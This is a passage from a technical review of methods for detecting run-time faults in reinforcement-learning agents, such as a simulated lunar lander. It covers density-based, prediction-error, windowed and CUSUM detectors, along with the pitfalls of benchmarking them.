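| Normal behaviour changes during a run | Tasks with distinct phases; much less in steady flight or driving | Detection, unless the monitor has a good model |
| The answer is needed within a few steps | Small, slow or rarely active faults | Detection and identification |

Run-time faults are not generally harder to detect than offline distribution shift. A monitor with an accurate model can compare each prediction with what happened next, which is impossible with unlabelled photographs. Detection becomes hard when the model is poor, when the sensor readings do not reveal the state, or when the policy does not issue the commands that would expose the fault.

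Neither run-time faults nor offline distribution shift is clearly easier to identify. In both settings, data cannot determine the cause without further assumptions. A machine with a run-time fault has many parts that could be responsible and little time to diagnose the problem, but it may be able to run a test.

The claim is most convincing for prediction. For offline shift, Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples from the training distribution that fall below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new examples below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. The method must fail for some shifts, but on a range of image and text benchmarks its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It needs a fixed collection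 of new examples.

No such collection exists for a damaged agent, because its future inputs depend on mistakes it has not yet made. The harm also need not grow in proportion to the damage: the drones flew normally at 10% damage and crashed at 30%. The warning signal that van Beers and colleagues found in the rotor speeds rises as control weakens, but it does not identify the cause or show how close the drone is to failure. A table of safe damage levels for one controller would not have applied to the other, which could still hover with more than half a blade missing.

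## Methods for detecting faults while the agent runs

Nearly every detector builds a description of normal operation from fault-free runs and scores how poorly each new step fits it. The methods differ in what they describe: the states, the policy's outputs, the transitions between states, a window of recent readings, or the reward. A detector will miss any fault that doesn't change the quantity it describes, however accurate the description is.

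### Distance from familiar states

The simplest detectors use only the current state. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state x lies from the average normal state μ, taking into account how the quantities vary together:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each quantity varies and how each pair varies together. Mittag and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the inverse stable when there is little data.

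Suppose that a healthy lander usually falls faster when it is higher, with a correlation of 0.9 between height and speed of descent. A lander that is two standard deviations higher than average and falling two standard deviations faster than average scores 4.2. A lander at the same height but falling two standard deviations slower than average scores 80, even though each of its readings is equally far from average.

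Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal states form one roughly elliptical cloud. A lander spends part of its run flying and part standing on the pad, and the average of the two may be a state it never occupies. That impossible state would still get the lowest score. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump K on each of the n recorded states and adding the bumps up:

p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h), with z = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

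Here d is the number of quantities, h is the width of the bumps, and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. If h is too small, every new state looks strange, and if it is too large, the gap between flying and standing disappears. The method also needs far more data as d grows. If ten values of each quantity give adequate coverage, two quantities need 100 combinations and the lander's eight need 100 million.

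An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a state and then reconstructs it, works better when there are many quantities to monitor. Its score is the reconstruction error, which should be large for unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues warn that a powerful autoencoder sometimes reconstructs abnormal inputs accurately too.

For policies that take images as input, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply Mahalanobis distance inside the policy network. This is an early version of their distance-based framework, and later versions call the method MDX. It works as follows:

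1. Run the policy and record f(s), the output of the network's last hidden layer, for each state s. The policy computes its action from these numbers.
2. Compress the recorded features to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis.
3. Group them by the action c that the policy chose, and calculate a mean μ_c and a covariance Σ_c for each group.
4. Score a new state by its distance from the nearest group:

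M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

If the features in each group are normally distributed, their squared distance from the group's mean follows a chi-squared distribution, so the threshold can come from a statistical table. With two features and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 5.99, so the lander that scored 4.2 is classed as normal and the one that scored 80 as abnormal. Taking the smallest distance over several groups can only lower the score, so the true false-alarm rate should be 5% or less if the features are normally distributed.

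Bad readings in the supposedly clean recordings would distort the means and covariances, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a robust version that finds the most compact subset of h recordings and estimates both from it alone.

Because MDX uses the policy's own features, it may miss anything the policy has learned to ignore, such as the roadside fire. Like every detector that checks each state separately, it also misses late readings and any change in the dynamics that the policy quickly corrects for.

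### Uncertainty in the policy and its value estimates

Some policies output a probability for each action and pick one at random. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, use the entropy of those probabilities as an anomaly score:

H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

If the lander's policy gives one action a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four actions are equally likely, it is 1.39, the maximum. The idea is that training lowers the entropy in the states the policy is trained on, so high entropy suggests an unfamiliar state. The method needs no extra model, and it needs recordings only to set a threshold.

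Sedlmeier and colleagues trained policies on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game, and counted states from newly generated levels as out-of-distribution. Policy entropy fell during training, but the fully trained policies were unreliable detectors, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.76. Snapshots of the same policies after a single update ranged from 0.71 to 0.78. Perhaps longer training lowers entropy in all states, including unfamiliar ones. To use the better detector, an operator would have to run a nearly untrained copy of the policy alongside the fully trained one.

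Entropy has other drawbacks as an anomaly score. It can be high in a familiar state where two actions are equally good, and it is always zero for a deterministic policy.

For agents that learn to estimate future reward, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses uncertainty about those estimates instead. With an ensemble, one can train several value networks Q₁, …, Q_M and take their disagreement as the score:

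z = variance over m of Q_m(s, a)

The networks in an ensemble should agree in situations that were common in their training and disagree elsewhere. Detection was reliable with ensembles but not with concrete dropout, which needs less computation and estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

Neither score includes the outcome of the action. When the lander's main engine fails, the state just before the first failed firing is ordinary, and the policy favors one action as strongly as usual. The scores can therefore rise only after the lander has fallen into an unfamiliar state.

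### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A detector that predicts the next state can react to the failed firing itself. RIQN, Danesh and Fern's recurrent network, uses earlier observations, but not the commands, to predict a range of values for each observation. Five networks each draw eight samples, and the score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the sensor readings.

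RIQN can also predict Δ steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. The score at step t then compares the current observation with a prediction made at step t − Δ, so a sudden jump should show up immediately, while a slow drift needs about Δ steps to build up its full effect on the score. Danesh and Fern say that the detection delay is at least Δ steps in this setting, but this does not follow from their formula.

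PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, includes the command. Haider and colleagues build and run it in six steps:

1. Record 50 fault-free runs. Use 45 to fit the model and keep five for setting the threshold.
2. Train five neural networks, each with its own random starting weights and its own resample of the data. Each takes the state sₜ and the command aₜ, and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every component of the next state.
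3. At run time, draw 200 possible next states from each network's distribution, which gives 1,000 in all.
4. Calculate the squared error between each of these samples and the observed next state, averaged over the d components.
5. Take the smallest of the 1,000 errors as the anomaly score:

zₜ = min over all samples ŝ of (1/d) · ‖ŝ − sₜ₊₁‖²

6. Raise an alarm if the score reaches the threshold τ.

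In training, each network minimises the following quantity for every component:

½ log σ² + (sₜ₊₁ − μ)² / 2σ²

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the first term, so widening the distribution lowers the loss only where outcomes really vary. The variances therefore reflect randomness in the world, such as gusts of wind, while disagreement among the five networks reflects a lack of data.

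Suppose the main engine normally changes the lander's vertical speed by about 2, and four samples of that change are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3. If the observed change is 2.2, the smallest squared error is 0.01. If the engine is dead and the change is −1, the smallest squared error is 7.84.

Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum of the errors, but the minimum worked best, because a transition then needs only one good match to count as normal. The drawback is that an outcome within the usual range will nearly always lie close to some sample. This helps to explain why PEDM failed on the time-correlated sensor noise described earlier, where the errors changed their pattern but not their size. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough samples the minimum error would approach zero even for abnormal transitions, but they did not see this happen with 200 samples per network.

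They tested the spread of the samples as a score too, and it was consistently worse than the prediction error. They suspect that the networks often make the same overconfident mistake. There is also a more basic limitation, which Mittag and colleagues' "ensemble disagreement" detector shares:

zₜ = (1/M) · Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

Here ŝₘ is the prediction of network m and s̄ is the average prediction. The formula does not use the observed next state, so a failed firing from a familiar state does not change the score.

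PEDM's weak point is its threshold, τ. Haider and colleagues compared setting τ to the highest score in the five held-out runs with setting it to the average score. They judged each choice by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal steps that set off an alarm. The highest score worked better in CartPole (F1 of 0.92, against 0.62 for the average), but the average worked better in HalfCheetah (0.83 against 0.60).

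Haider and colleagues blame the length of the runs. If normal scores were interchangeable, the chance that a new score exceeds the highest of n earlier ones would be 1/(n + 1). CartPole's five runs supply 1,000 scores, which implies a false alarm about once in 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah's five runs supply 5,000, so its threshold is unintentionally stricter. They call their rule only a first step.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

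Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a detector has scored 99 normal steps, and a new normal step is interchangeable with them, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The new score then has a 5% chance of exceeding the fifth-highest old score. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

Prashant and colleagues apply this idea to an ensemble of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each network compresses and reconstructs the next state s₂, given the current state s₁. Its reconstruction error should be small for transitions that were common in training. To calibrate the detector, they record M further steps in the training environment and sort the 5M errors from smallest to largest. The threshold r is the error at position δ · 5M. The detector classifies a new transition as out-of-distribution only if all five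 errors are at least r.

According to Prashant and colleagues, this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ if the calibration set is large and representative. With δ = 0.05, the detector should catch 95% of abnormal transitions.

The calibration data contain no abnormal transitions, so they show only that any one network's error on a new normal transition will reach r with a probability of about 1 − δ. Extending this to abnormal transitions requires assuming that the network reconstructs them no better than normal ones. A frozen sensor could violate this assumption, because a constant reading may be easier to reconstruct than a changing one.

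If the assumption holds and δ = 0.05, a single network will flag at least 95% of abnormal transitions, but also about 95% of normal ones. Prashant and colleagues admit that this false-positive rate is high and use the ensemble to reduce it. However, requiring all five networks to agree also lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 1 − 5 × 0.05, or 75%, because in the worst case each network misses a different 5% of the abnormal transitions.

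The guarantee also holds only on average over interchangeable steps, and the steps of a landing are not interchangeable, since errors may be larger at touchdown than in free fall. An operator could instead set the threshold near the top of the calibration scores, which would limit false alarms but not guarantee that faults are detected. No calibration method can guarantee both without data on faults or assumptions about them.

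Prashant and colleagues' detector has an advantage over PEDM when the computer corrupts the policy's output. PEDM can miss this fault because the wrong command still has its normal effect. The detector's networks receive only the two states in a transition and learn which states normally follow s₁ under the healthy policy, so a wrong command can produce a pair that is unusual for that policy.

### Calibrating each time step

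*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* introduces ACTI, which is meant to distinguish abnormal steps from those that are merely hard to predict, such as a touchdown.

It uses two small neural networks. The forward model predicts the change in state, sₜ₊₁ − sₜ, from sₜ and the command aₜ. The reverse model starts from sₜ₊₁ and the same command, and predicts the step back to sₜ. ACTI treats the errors of both models as normally distributed, which turns each error into a log-probability, and takes the difference:

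iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

A step that is hard to predict should be hard in both directions, so the difficulty should largely cancel.

ACTI then compares iₜ with its normal value at the same point in a run:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the difference at step t over 20 fault-free runs. The absolute value is needed because a fault can raise or lower the difference. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, using the signed difference as the score gave an AUROC of 0.49, while using its distance from normal gave 0.92.

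Finally, ACTI averages the last 20 values:

Sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₉) / 20

Suppose z is 0.8 in normal operation, a fault raises it to 3, and an alarm sounds when the average of z over the last 20 steps exceeds 1.3. The average reaches 1.35 on the fifth abnormal step. A single step with z = 9 raises it only to 1.21, so averaging suppresses isolated errors but can also hide a brief fault. In the paper's tests at middle severity, increasing the window from one step to 20 lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

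The reverse model turned out to be unnecessary. A forward-only variant, ACTI-Forward, replaces iₜ with −log q_f and keeps the calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was not significantly different from ACTI's, and it raised alarms about two steps earlier, so the paper recommends it over the full method. Calibration at each time step may already remove most of the difficulty that the reverse model was meant to cancel. The two models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may largely overlap.

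Calibrating each time step separately, instead of using one mean and standard deviation for the whole run, shortened the detection delay by about 16 steps at middle severity. This works when every run follows roughly the same schedule. A delivery robot could be on a ramp at step 300 one day and in a lift the next, so it has no normal value for that step and would need to calibrate by activity or location.

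ACTI sets its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from another 20 fault-free runs, so about 5% of normal steps trigger a false alarm, or about 25 in a 500-step run. Averaging tends to bunch these steps together.

### Patterns over a window of readings

Nasvytis and colleagues' DEXTER checks recent readings for changes in their pattern and needs no model of the dynamics. At each step, it takes the last ten values of every state component and uses the software package tsfresh to convert each set of ten into a long list of statistics, including the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strength of various frequencies. Nasvytis and colleagues chose a broad list to avoid tailoring the detector to any particular fault.

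For each component, an isolation forest then scores the statistics. This algorithm repeatedly splits the normal data at random values until each point is alone, and unusual points need fewer splits. If ten speeds lie between 1 and 2 and another is 9, the first random cut between 1 and 9 isolates the outlier with a probability of seven in eight. DEXTER's score is the average over the m components:

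Aₜ = (1/m) · Σ_d IF_d(features of the last ten values of component d)

DEXTER can therefore detect when errors begin to persist from one step to the next, even if each reading is plausible. But it does not use the commands, so it may miss a motor that responds wrongly while the readings keep their usual pattern over time. It can also miss a broken relation between two components, because it analyses each one separately. Averaging the lander's eight terms weakens the signal from a fault in a single sensor, since the fault changes only one of them.

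Lyapunov divergence, another window-based detector in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, finds the stretch of normal data most similar to the present run and measures how quickly the run moves away from it. If D₀ is the initial distance between the two and D_h is the distance h steps later, the score is the average of log(D_h / D₀) over h = 1, …, H. The score is meant to detect a loss of stability, but random noise can also drive the two apart.

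Some methods may be too slow to use while the agent runs. The table gives the median computing times that *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports over six simulated tasks.

| Detector | Information it uses | Microseconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.04 |
| Kernel density | State | 38 |
| ACTI | State, command, next state | 1.7 |
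| PEDM | State, command, next state | 222 |
| DEXTER | Last few readings | 18,439 |

For a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds, PEDM would take about 1% of each control period, so ACTI's greater speed would matter only on a slow processor or in a much faster control loop. DEXTER would take nearly the whole period. It took about 4 milliseconds per step on the lander task and 117 milliseconds on the largest task.

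### Falling reward

Operators who mainly care about performance can monitor the reward. A simple way is to compare the average reward with its past value, but this wastes information, because some parts of a run are much more variable than others. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, weight the rewards according to how they vary:

score = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

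Here X is the vector of rewards in order, Σ is their covariance matrix over past healthy runs, and 1 is a vector of ones. A low score triggers the alarm. If the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers all of them by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fault more often.

Suppose a run has two independent halves, and the reward has a variance of 1 in the first half and 4 in the second. The formula gives them weights of 1 and ¼. If a fault lowers both rewards by ε, the weighted score falls by 1.12ε of its standard deviations, and the plain average falls by 0.89ε of its own. Reaching the same certainty with the plain average would therefore take about 56% more runs.

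In practice, rewards at different steps also depend on one another. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations that lasted for hundreds of steps, so a threshold calculated as if steps were independent would give the wrong false-alarm rate. They assume instead that whole runs are independent and follow the same distribution. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw complete runs at random from the healthy recordings, calculate the score each time, and choose the value that gives the desired false-alarm rate. Drawing complete runs preserves the correlations within each run. They used up to 10,000 healthy runs, though 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

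Some faults reduce the reward only in certain parts of a run. For these, Greenberg and Mannor's second test subtracts the normal rewards from the observed ones, multiplies the difference by Σ⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest entries. Both tests can produce a result before a run ends.

The reward is often impractical to measure after deployment, and calculating it from the machine's own sensors is risky because a faulty sensor corrupts the reward too. The cart with the biased position sensor stopped two units from its target while its reading was close to zero, so a reward calculated from that reading would have been nearly perfect. However, Greenberg and Mannor note that the tests work on any signal that repeats from run to run, not just rewards. For example, one could apply them to PEDM's prediction errors.

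### Adding up evidence over time

A small fault may never push any single score over a sensible threshold. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the monitored number, ν is its normal average and k is a small allowance called the slack. An alarm sounds when the sum gₜ exceeds a threshold h. The slack makes the sum tend downwards in normal operation. The limit at zero stops the sum from becoming so negative during a long fault-free period that a later fault would take longer to detect.

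With ν = 0, k = 0.25 and h = 1.6, three normal values of 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3 leave the sum at 0.05. A fault then produces the values 0.9, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.6, which take the sum to 0.70, 0.65, 1.50 and 1.85. The alarm sounds on the fourth of these steps, when the sum exceeds h, even though no single value exceeds 1.1.

CUSUM's reliability depends on the signal it monitors. The height of a lander without faults falls throughout its descent, so applying CUSUM to raw height can trigger a false alarm. Prediction errors are a better input, ideally calibrated for each stage of the run.

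If the distribution of e is known both before the fault (p₀) and after it (p_f), the best quantity to add up is the log-likelihood ratio, log[p_f(eₜ) / p₀(eₜ)]. Its average after onset is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much evidence each step provides. Let γ be the average number of steps between false alarms. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, the shortest possible worst-case average delay approaches

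delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

and that CUSUM achieves it. "Worst case" means the least favourable history before onset, such as a sum that has just returned to zero.

For a normally distributed error whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, ln(γ) is 9.21. A shift of half a standard deviation then gives D = 0.125 and a delay of about 74 steps, while a shift of two standard deviations gives D = 2 and a delay of about 5 steps. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, whereas reducing false alarms to one per million steps lengthens it by only half.

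These figures are approximate because the formula describes a limit. At this false-alarm rate, David Siegmund's more precise approximation gives CUSUM an average delay of about 50 steps for the smaller shift and four to five for the larger. Both calculations assume a CUSUM tuned to the exact size of the shift, so an unforeseen fault will usually take longer to detect.

They also assume that the errors at different steps are independent, both before and after the fault. If each error instead carries over 0.9 of the previous one, with the same overall spread, successive errors are so similar that each step provides only a nineteenth as much evidence of a shift in the mean. By the formula, a detector that accounts for this correlation needs about 1,400 steps instead of 74, nearly three times the length of a lander's run. A CUSUM that ignores the correlation will add up ordinary stretches of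 similar errors and raise many more false alarms.

In a control loop, consecutive states are always related, so the independence assumption has to go. If the monitor observes the full state, it can compare transition functions instead, and the evidence per step becomes an average over the states and actions that occur after the fault:

I_π = average over s and a of D( P_f(· | s, a) ‖ P₀(· | s, a) )

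Banerjee, Liu and How calculated this quantity for their warehouse, and the delay is now roughly ln(γ) / I_π. A weaker condition, which Tze Leung Lai studied in 1998, replaces independence. The average log-likelihood ratio per step must converge quickly enough to a constant, which here is I_π.

The formula therefore depends on the policy. Suppose a fault in the main engine shifts the outcome of each firing by two standard deviations (D = 2), but the policy fires that engine on only a quarter of the steps. Then I_π is 0.5 and the delay grows from 5 steps to about 18. The dormant faults described earlier are the extreme case, with an I_π of zero. The formula is less reliable for a single landing, where most of the firing may happen near the end, leaving too little time for the average to stabilize.

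Practical detectors seldom know P_f, so they add up anomaly scores instead of log-likelihood ratios and lose the optimality guarantee. Danesh and Fern apply CUSUM to RIQN's scores with fixed values for the threshold and the slack. Nasvytis and colleagues apply it to DEXTER's scores and call the result DEXTER+C:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

Ā is the average score in normal operation. To set the threshold, they find the highest value the sum reaches in each fault-free run and choose a level that only 1% of those runs exceed. This counts false alarms per run instead of per step, so the steps do not have to be independent.

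The 1% target may still be optimistic. The published algorithm's calibration leaves out the limit at zero that applies at run time, so it records lower sums than the monitor will produce. The formula also has no slack term, so the sum does not tend to fall back in normal operation and wanders further from zero the longer a run lasts. A threshold calibrated on 200-step runs would give more false alarms per run on a machine that operates for 2,000 steps.

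## How well detectors work, and how the test changes the answer

Published scores for fault detectors range from chance to nearly perfect, and much of that range comes from how researchers test them. Müller and colleagues raised this problem in 2022, calling most earlier work "traditional AD [anomaly detection] problems in disguise". In their view, researchers had used a reinforcement-learning agent as a source of data for an ordinary pattern-recognition task.

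Müller and colleagues thought that an ordinary computer-vision model could very likely spot the changes used in some tests of detectors, without knowing anything about the agent's actions. In one of their examples, Zhang and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis-distance detector by adding random or adversarial noise to an agent's observations, or by replacing some of them with observations from a different environment. In another, Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a policy-entropy detector on new game levels. In a third, the experimenters flipped the observations vertically. Müller and colleagues also doubted that simple sensor noise is worth detecting, since engineers can easily anticipate it and train a policy to withstand it.

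This claim came without experiments to support it, but later results offer a rough check. If a detector that uses only the readings can pick out a fault almost perfectly, detecting that fault is pattern recognition.

### One lander and nine faults

*OOD-RL-Bench*, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, uses one trained policy for *Lunar Lander*. They fitted eight detectors to 30 healthy runs, then tested each detector on 20 runs for each of nine faults. They added five of the faults to recordings of healthy runs and applied the other four while the simulator was running.

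The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault, along with its false-positive rate at 95% detection and its average delay. "Window statistics" are summaries of the last few readings, such as their average and spread.

| Fault | Added to | Best detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
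| Dropout to zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and spread out | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0.0 |
| Late readings | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Live run | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 |
| All movements enlarged | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 |
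| Movements enlarged gradually | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 |
| Movements enlarged for one action | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 |

The first four rows support Müller and colleagues' criticism. The best detectors in those rows model the readings rather than the effects of commands, and they raise an alarm within a step on average. The shuffling test may be easier than the fault it represents. Mittag and colleagues compare it to cross-talk between sensors, but two swapped wires would leave each signal smooth, whereas shuffling makes the height reading jump from one step to the next.

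Kernel density did best on the stuck command, although it had no information about the engine. The lander soon drifts into states that a healthy lander rarely visits, and the detector responds to those states. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating this result as a diagnosis of the actuator.

Even the best detector was of little use for detecting late readings or the fault in a single action. To catch 95% of the abnormal steps, it would have to raise false alarms on 85% to 88% of the healthy ones, compared with about 95% for random guessing.

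An operator has to choose a detector before knowing which fault will occur. PEDM had the highest average over all nine faults, at 0.874, followed by window statistics at 0.839 and kernel density at 0.730. Picking the best detector for each fault in hindsight would have raised the average only to 0.893. These averages give every fault equal weight, and nobody knows how often each would occur on a real machine. Ziegler and colleagues give a similar caution about their own robot tests, describing the faults as a constructed stress test rather than a sample of how often hardware fails.

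The scores also depend on the size of the fault. Mittag and colleagues varied it for one fault and one detector, PEDM:

| Increase in every movement | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.608 | 70% |
| 30% | 0.714 | 56% |
| 60% | 0.826 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.882 | 29% |
| 120% | 0.927 | 17% |

The headline AUROC of 0.927 is for a lander whose every movement is more than twice its normal size. A 15% change, which seems a more likely result of wear, lowers the AUROC to 0.608.

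### Good rankings and late alarms

PEDM had the highest AUROC but was the slowest to detect faults. Its average delay was 272 steps, with a fault it never detected counted as the maximum of 334. Window statistics took 49 steps on average.

The cause is PEDM's threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score in held-out healthy data. Suppose healthy steps usually score between 1 and 3, and faulty ones between 4 and 6. The AUROC would then be 1 or very close to it. But if a single hard touchdown in the held-out data scored 10, the threshold would be 10 and none of the faulty steps would trigger the alarm.

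When all movements were enlarged, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27. Many operators would accept the lower AUROC to get an alarm 270 steps earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to PEDM, because most of the other detectors used a looser threshold, set at a high percentile of the healthy scores.

Nasvytis and colleagues had found the same mismatch in different tasks. They applied the CUSUM rule from DEXTER+C to PEDM's scores. When a large constant offset altered the actions in CartPole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.00 and the alarm sounded after about one step. With the same type of fault in Reacher, the AUROC was 0.98 but the alarm took 192 steps to sound, in runs of about 200 steps.

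A later study from the *OOD-RL-Bench* group set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of healthy scores and measured an average delay of only 12.5 steps. The study's easier mix of faults can't fully explain the shorter delay, because PEDM had needed at least 115 steps for every fault in the first benchmark. The threshold that made detection faster also caused false alarms on about 5% of healthy steps. The 12.5-step delay is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 19 steps.

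Random alarms can make a useless detector seem fast. CUSUM had the shortest delay of the eight detectors for the fault in a single action, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance. It presumably raised false alarms that happened to come after the fault began.

One remedy is to combine accuracy and timing in a single score. *ReAP* (2026), which tests failure monitors for robots in simulation and on real machines, uses a score that rewards early detection and penalises missed failures and false alarms. Such a score depends on how its designers weigh late alarms against false ones, so it is most useful alongside separate figures for accuracy and timing.

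### Scores that rise in healthy runs

Comparing scores after onset with scores before it in the same run gives a misleading AUROC if scores also change during a healthy run. For example, a detector that returned only the current time step number would get a perfect AUROC of 1, because every step after onset has a higher number than every step before it.

Matched-time comparison prevents this. For each faulty run, Mittag and colleagues take a healthy run with the same random seed and compare the faulty run's scores after the fault begins with the healthy run's scores at the same time steps. The step counter would give the same numbers in both runs, so its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

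The Lyapunov-divergence detector's average AUROC was 0.901 in the before-and-after comparison but only 0.539 in the matched-time one. Mittag and colleagues also labelled the steps from 166 onwards in healthy runs as faulty. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.812 on this imaginary fault, so most of its apparent skill came from scores that rise late in any run.

PEDM fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. By contrast, a before-and-after comparison would probably make kernel density look worse than it is, because its scores tend to fall during a healthy run and it got 0.376 on the imaginary fault.

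Earlier papers, including those by Haider and colleagues and by Nasvytis and colleagues, used before-and-after comparisons. They started the fault at a random moment, but the steps after onset still come later in the run than the steps before it, so the problem remains. Some of their results look like effects of drift. In CartPole, Nasvytis and colleagues reported AUROCs for DEXTER of 0.72 to 0.76 on tiny disturbances and 0.55 to 0.71 on severe ones. They attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe faults to its need for a long window of readings. That might explain a slow response to a large fault, but not why a tiny one should be easier to detect.

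Drift in DEXTER's scores on healthy runs would explain this, but the evidence is mixed. The later study by Mittag's group tested DEXTER on such runs in six other environments and found no significant drift.

Matched-time comparison pools all the steps after onset instead of comparing each step only with the same step in the other run, so drift within that period can still blur the result. With a live fault, the two runs may also be at different stages. At step 300, a healthy lander may be standing on its pad while its twin with the stuck command is still in the air. A detector that merely scored flying higher than standing would then get credit for detecting the fault. Mittag and colleagues accept this because the fault did cause the difference. The method can only be used to grade detectors, because a deployed machine has no healthy twin to compare with when deciding whether to raise an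 alarm.

### A larger test with ten policies per task

In November 2026, the same three researchers published a larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, to test their own detector, ACTI. The study compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: Lunar Lander, Acrobot, the runner HalfCheetah, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a simplified Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the whole procedure with each one. Runs of a single policy all reflect that policy's particular behavior, so adding more of them can make a result look more certain than it is.

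They also chose the fault sizes without looking at any detector's scores. For each combination of environment and fault, they measured how much the fault changed the run and picked five sizes whose effects ranged from about 20% to 100% of the largest they could produce.

This procedure failed for 15 of the 54 combinations. In some, a higher setting had a smaller effect or there were too few distinct levels. In others, the simulation became unstable, or the policy used the affected action too rarely or too often. Only four faults passed in all six environments: sensor noise, dropout, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. The researchers had planned to require at least six such faults, but lowered the minimum after seeing which combinations passed and before testing any detector.

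Only these four faults count towards the main ranking. Late readings and the fault in a single action, the two hardest in the first benchmark, each failed the screening in four of the six environments. The high scores in the next table are therefore averages over mostly easy faults.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11.1 |
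| ACTI without commands | 0.949 | 15% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 12.5 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46.4 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22% | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% | 53.1 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 61% | 47.2 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 83% | 225.3 |

ACTI's lead over PEDM was statistically significant and came mainly from weak faults. At the smallest fault size, ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827, while at the largest sizes their scores differed by 0.01 to 0.02.

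It is less clear that ACTI models the dynamics better than PEDM. Unlike PEDM, ACTI averages its score over 20 steps. This averaging added 0.040 at the middle fault size, which is about as large as ACTI's overall lead of 0.041.

The reverse model brought no significant gain. ACTI-Forward, which leaves it out, reached about 0.960. The single forward model in the table, which has neither averaging nor calibration at each time step, reached only 0.911. Averaging and calibration seem to matter more than the choice of network. They might also help PEDM, but the study did not test this.

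### How much the commands help

Giving ACTI the commands appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot for the same study, which used one policy and before-and-after comparisons. The gain was 0.010 in the main study, which used ten policies per environment and matched-time comparisons.

Drift probably accounts for part of the difference. When the researchers labelled the later part of healthy runs as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors reported a significant "fault". These included ACTI but not the version without commands, so a before-and-after comparison would favour ACTI. But the number of policies also changed, so the two figures do not show how much of the reduction came from matching.

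The average of 0.010 also hides large differences between faults. The study reports separate results for combinations that passed the screening in only some environments, averaged over the five fault sizes. A selection:

| Environment and fault | ACTI without commands | ACTI | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, late readings | 0.517 | about 0.68 | 0.733 |
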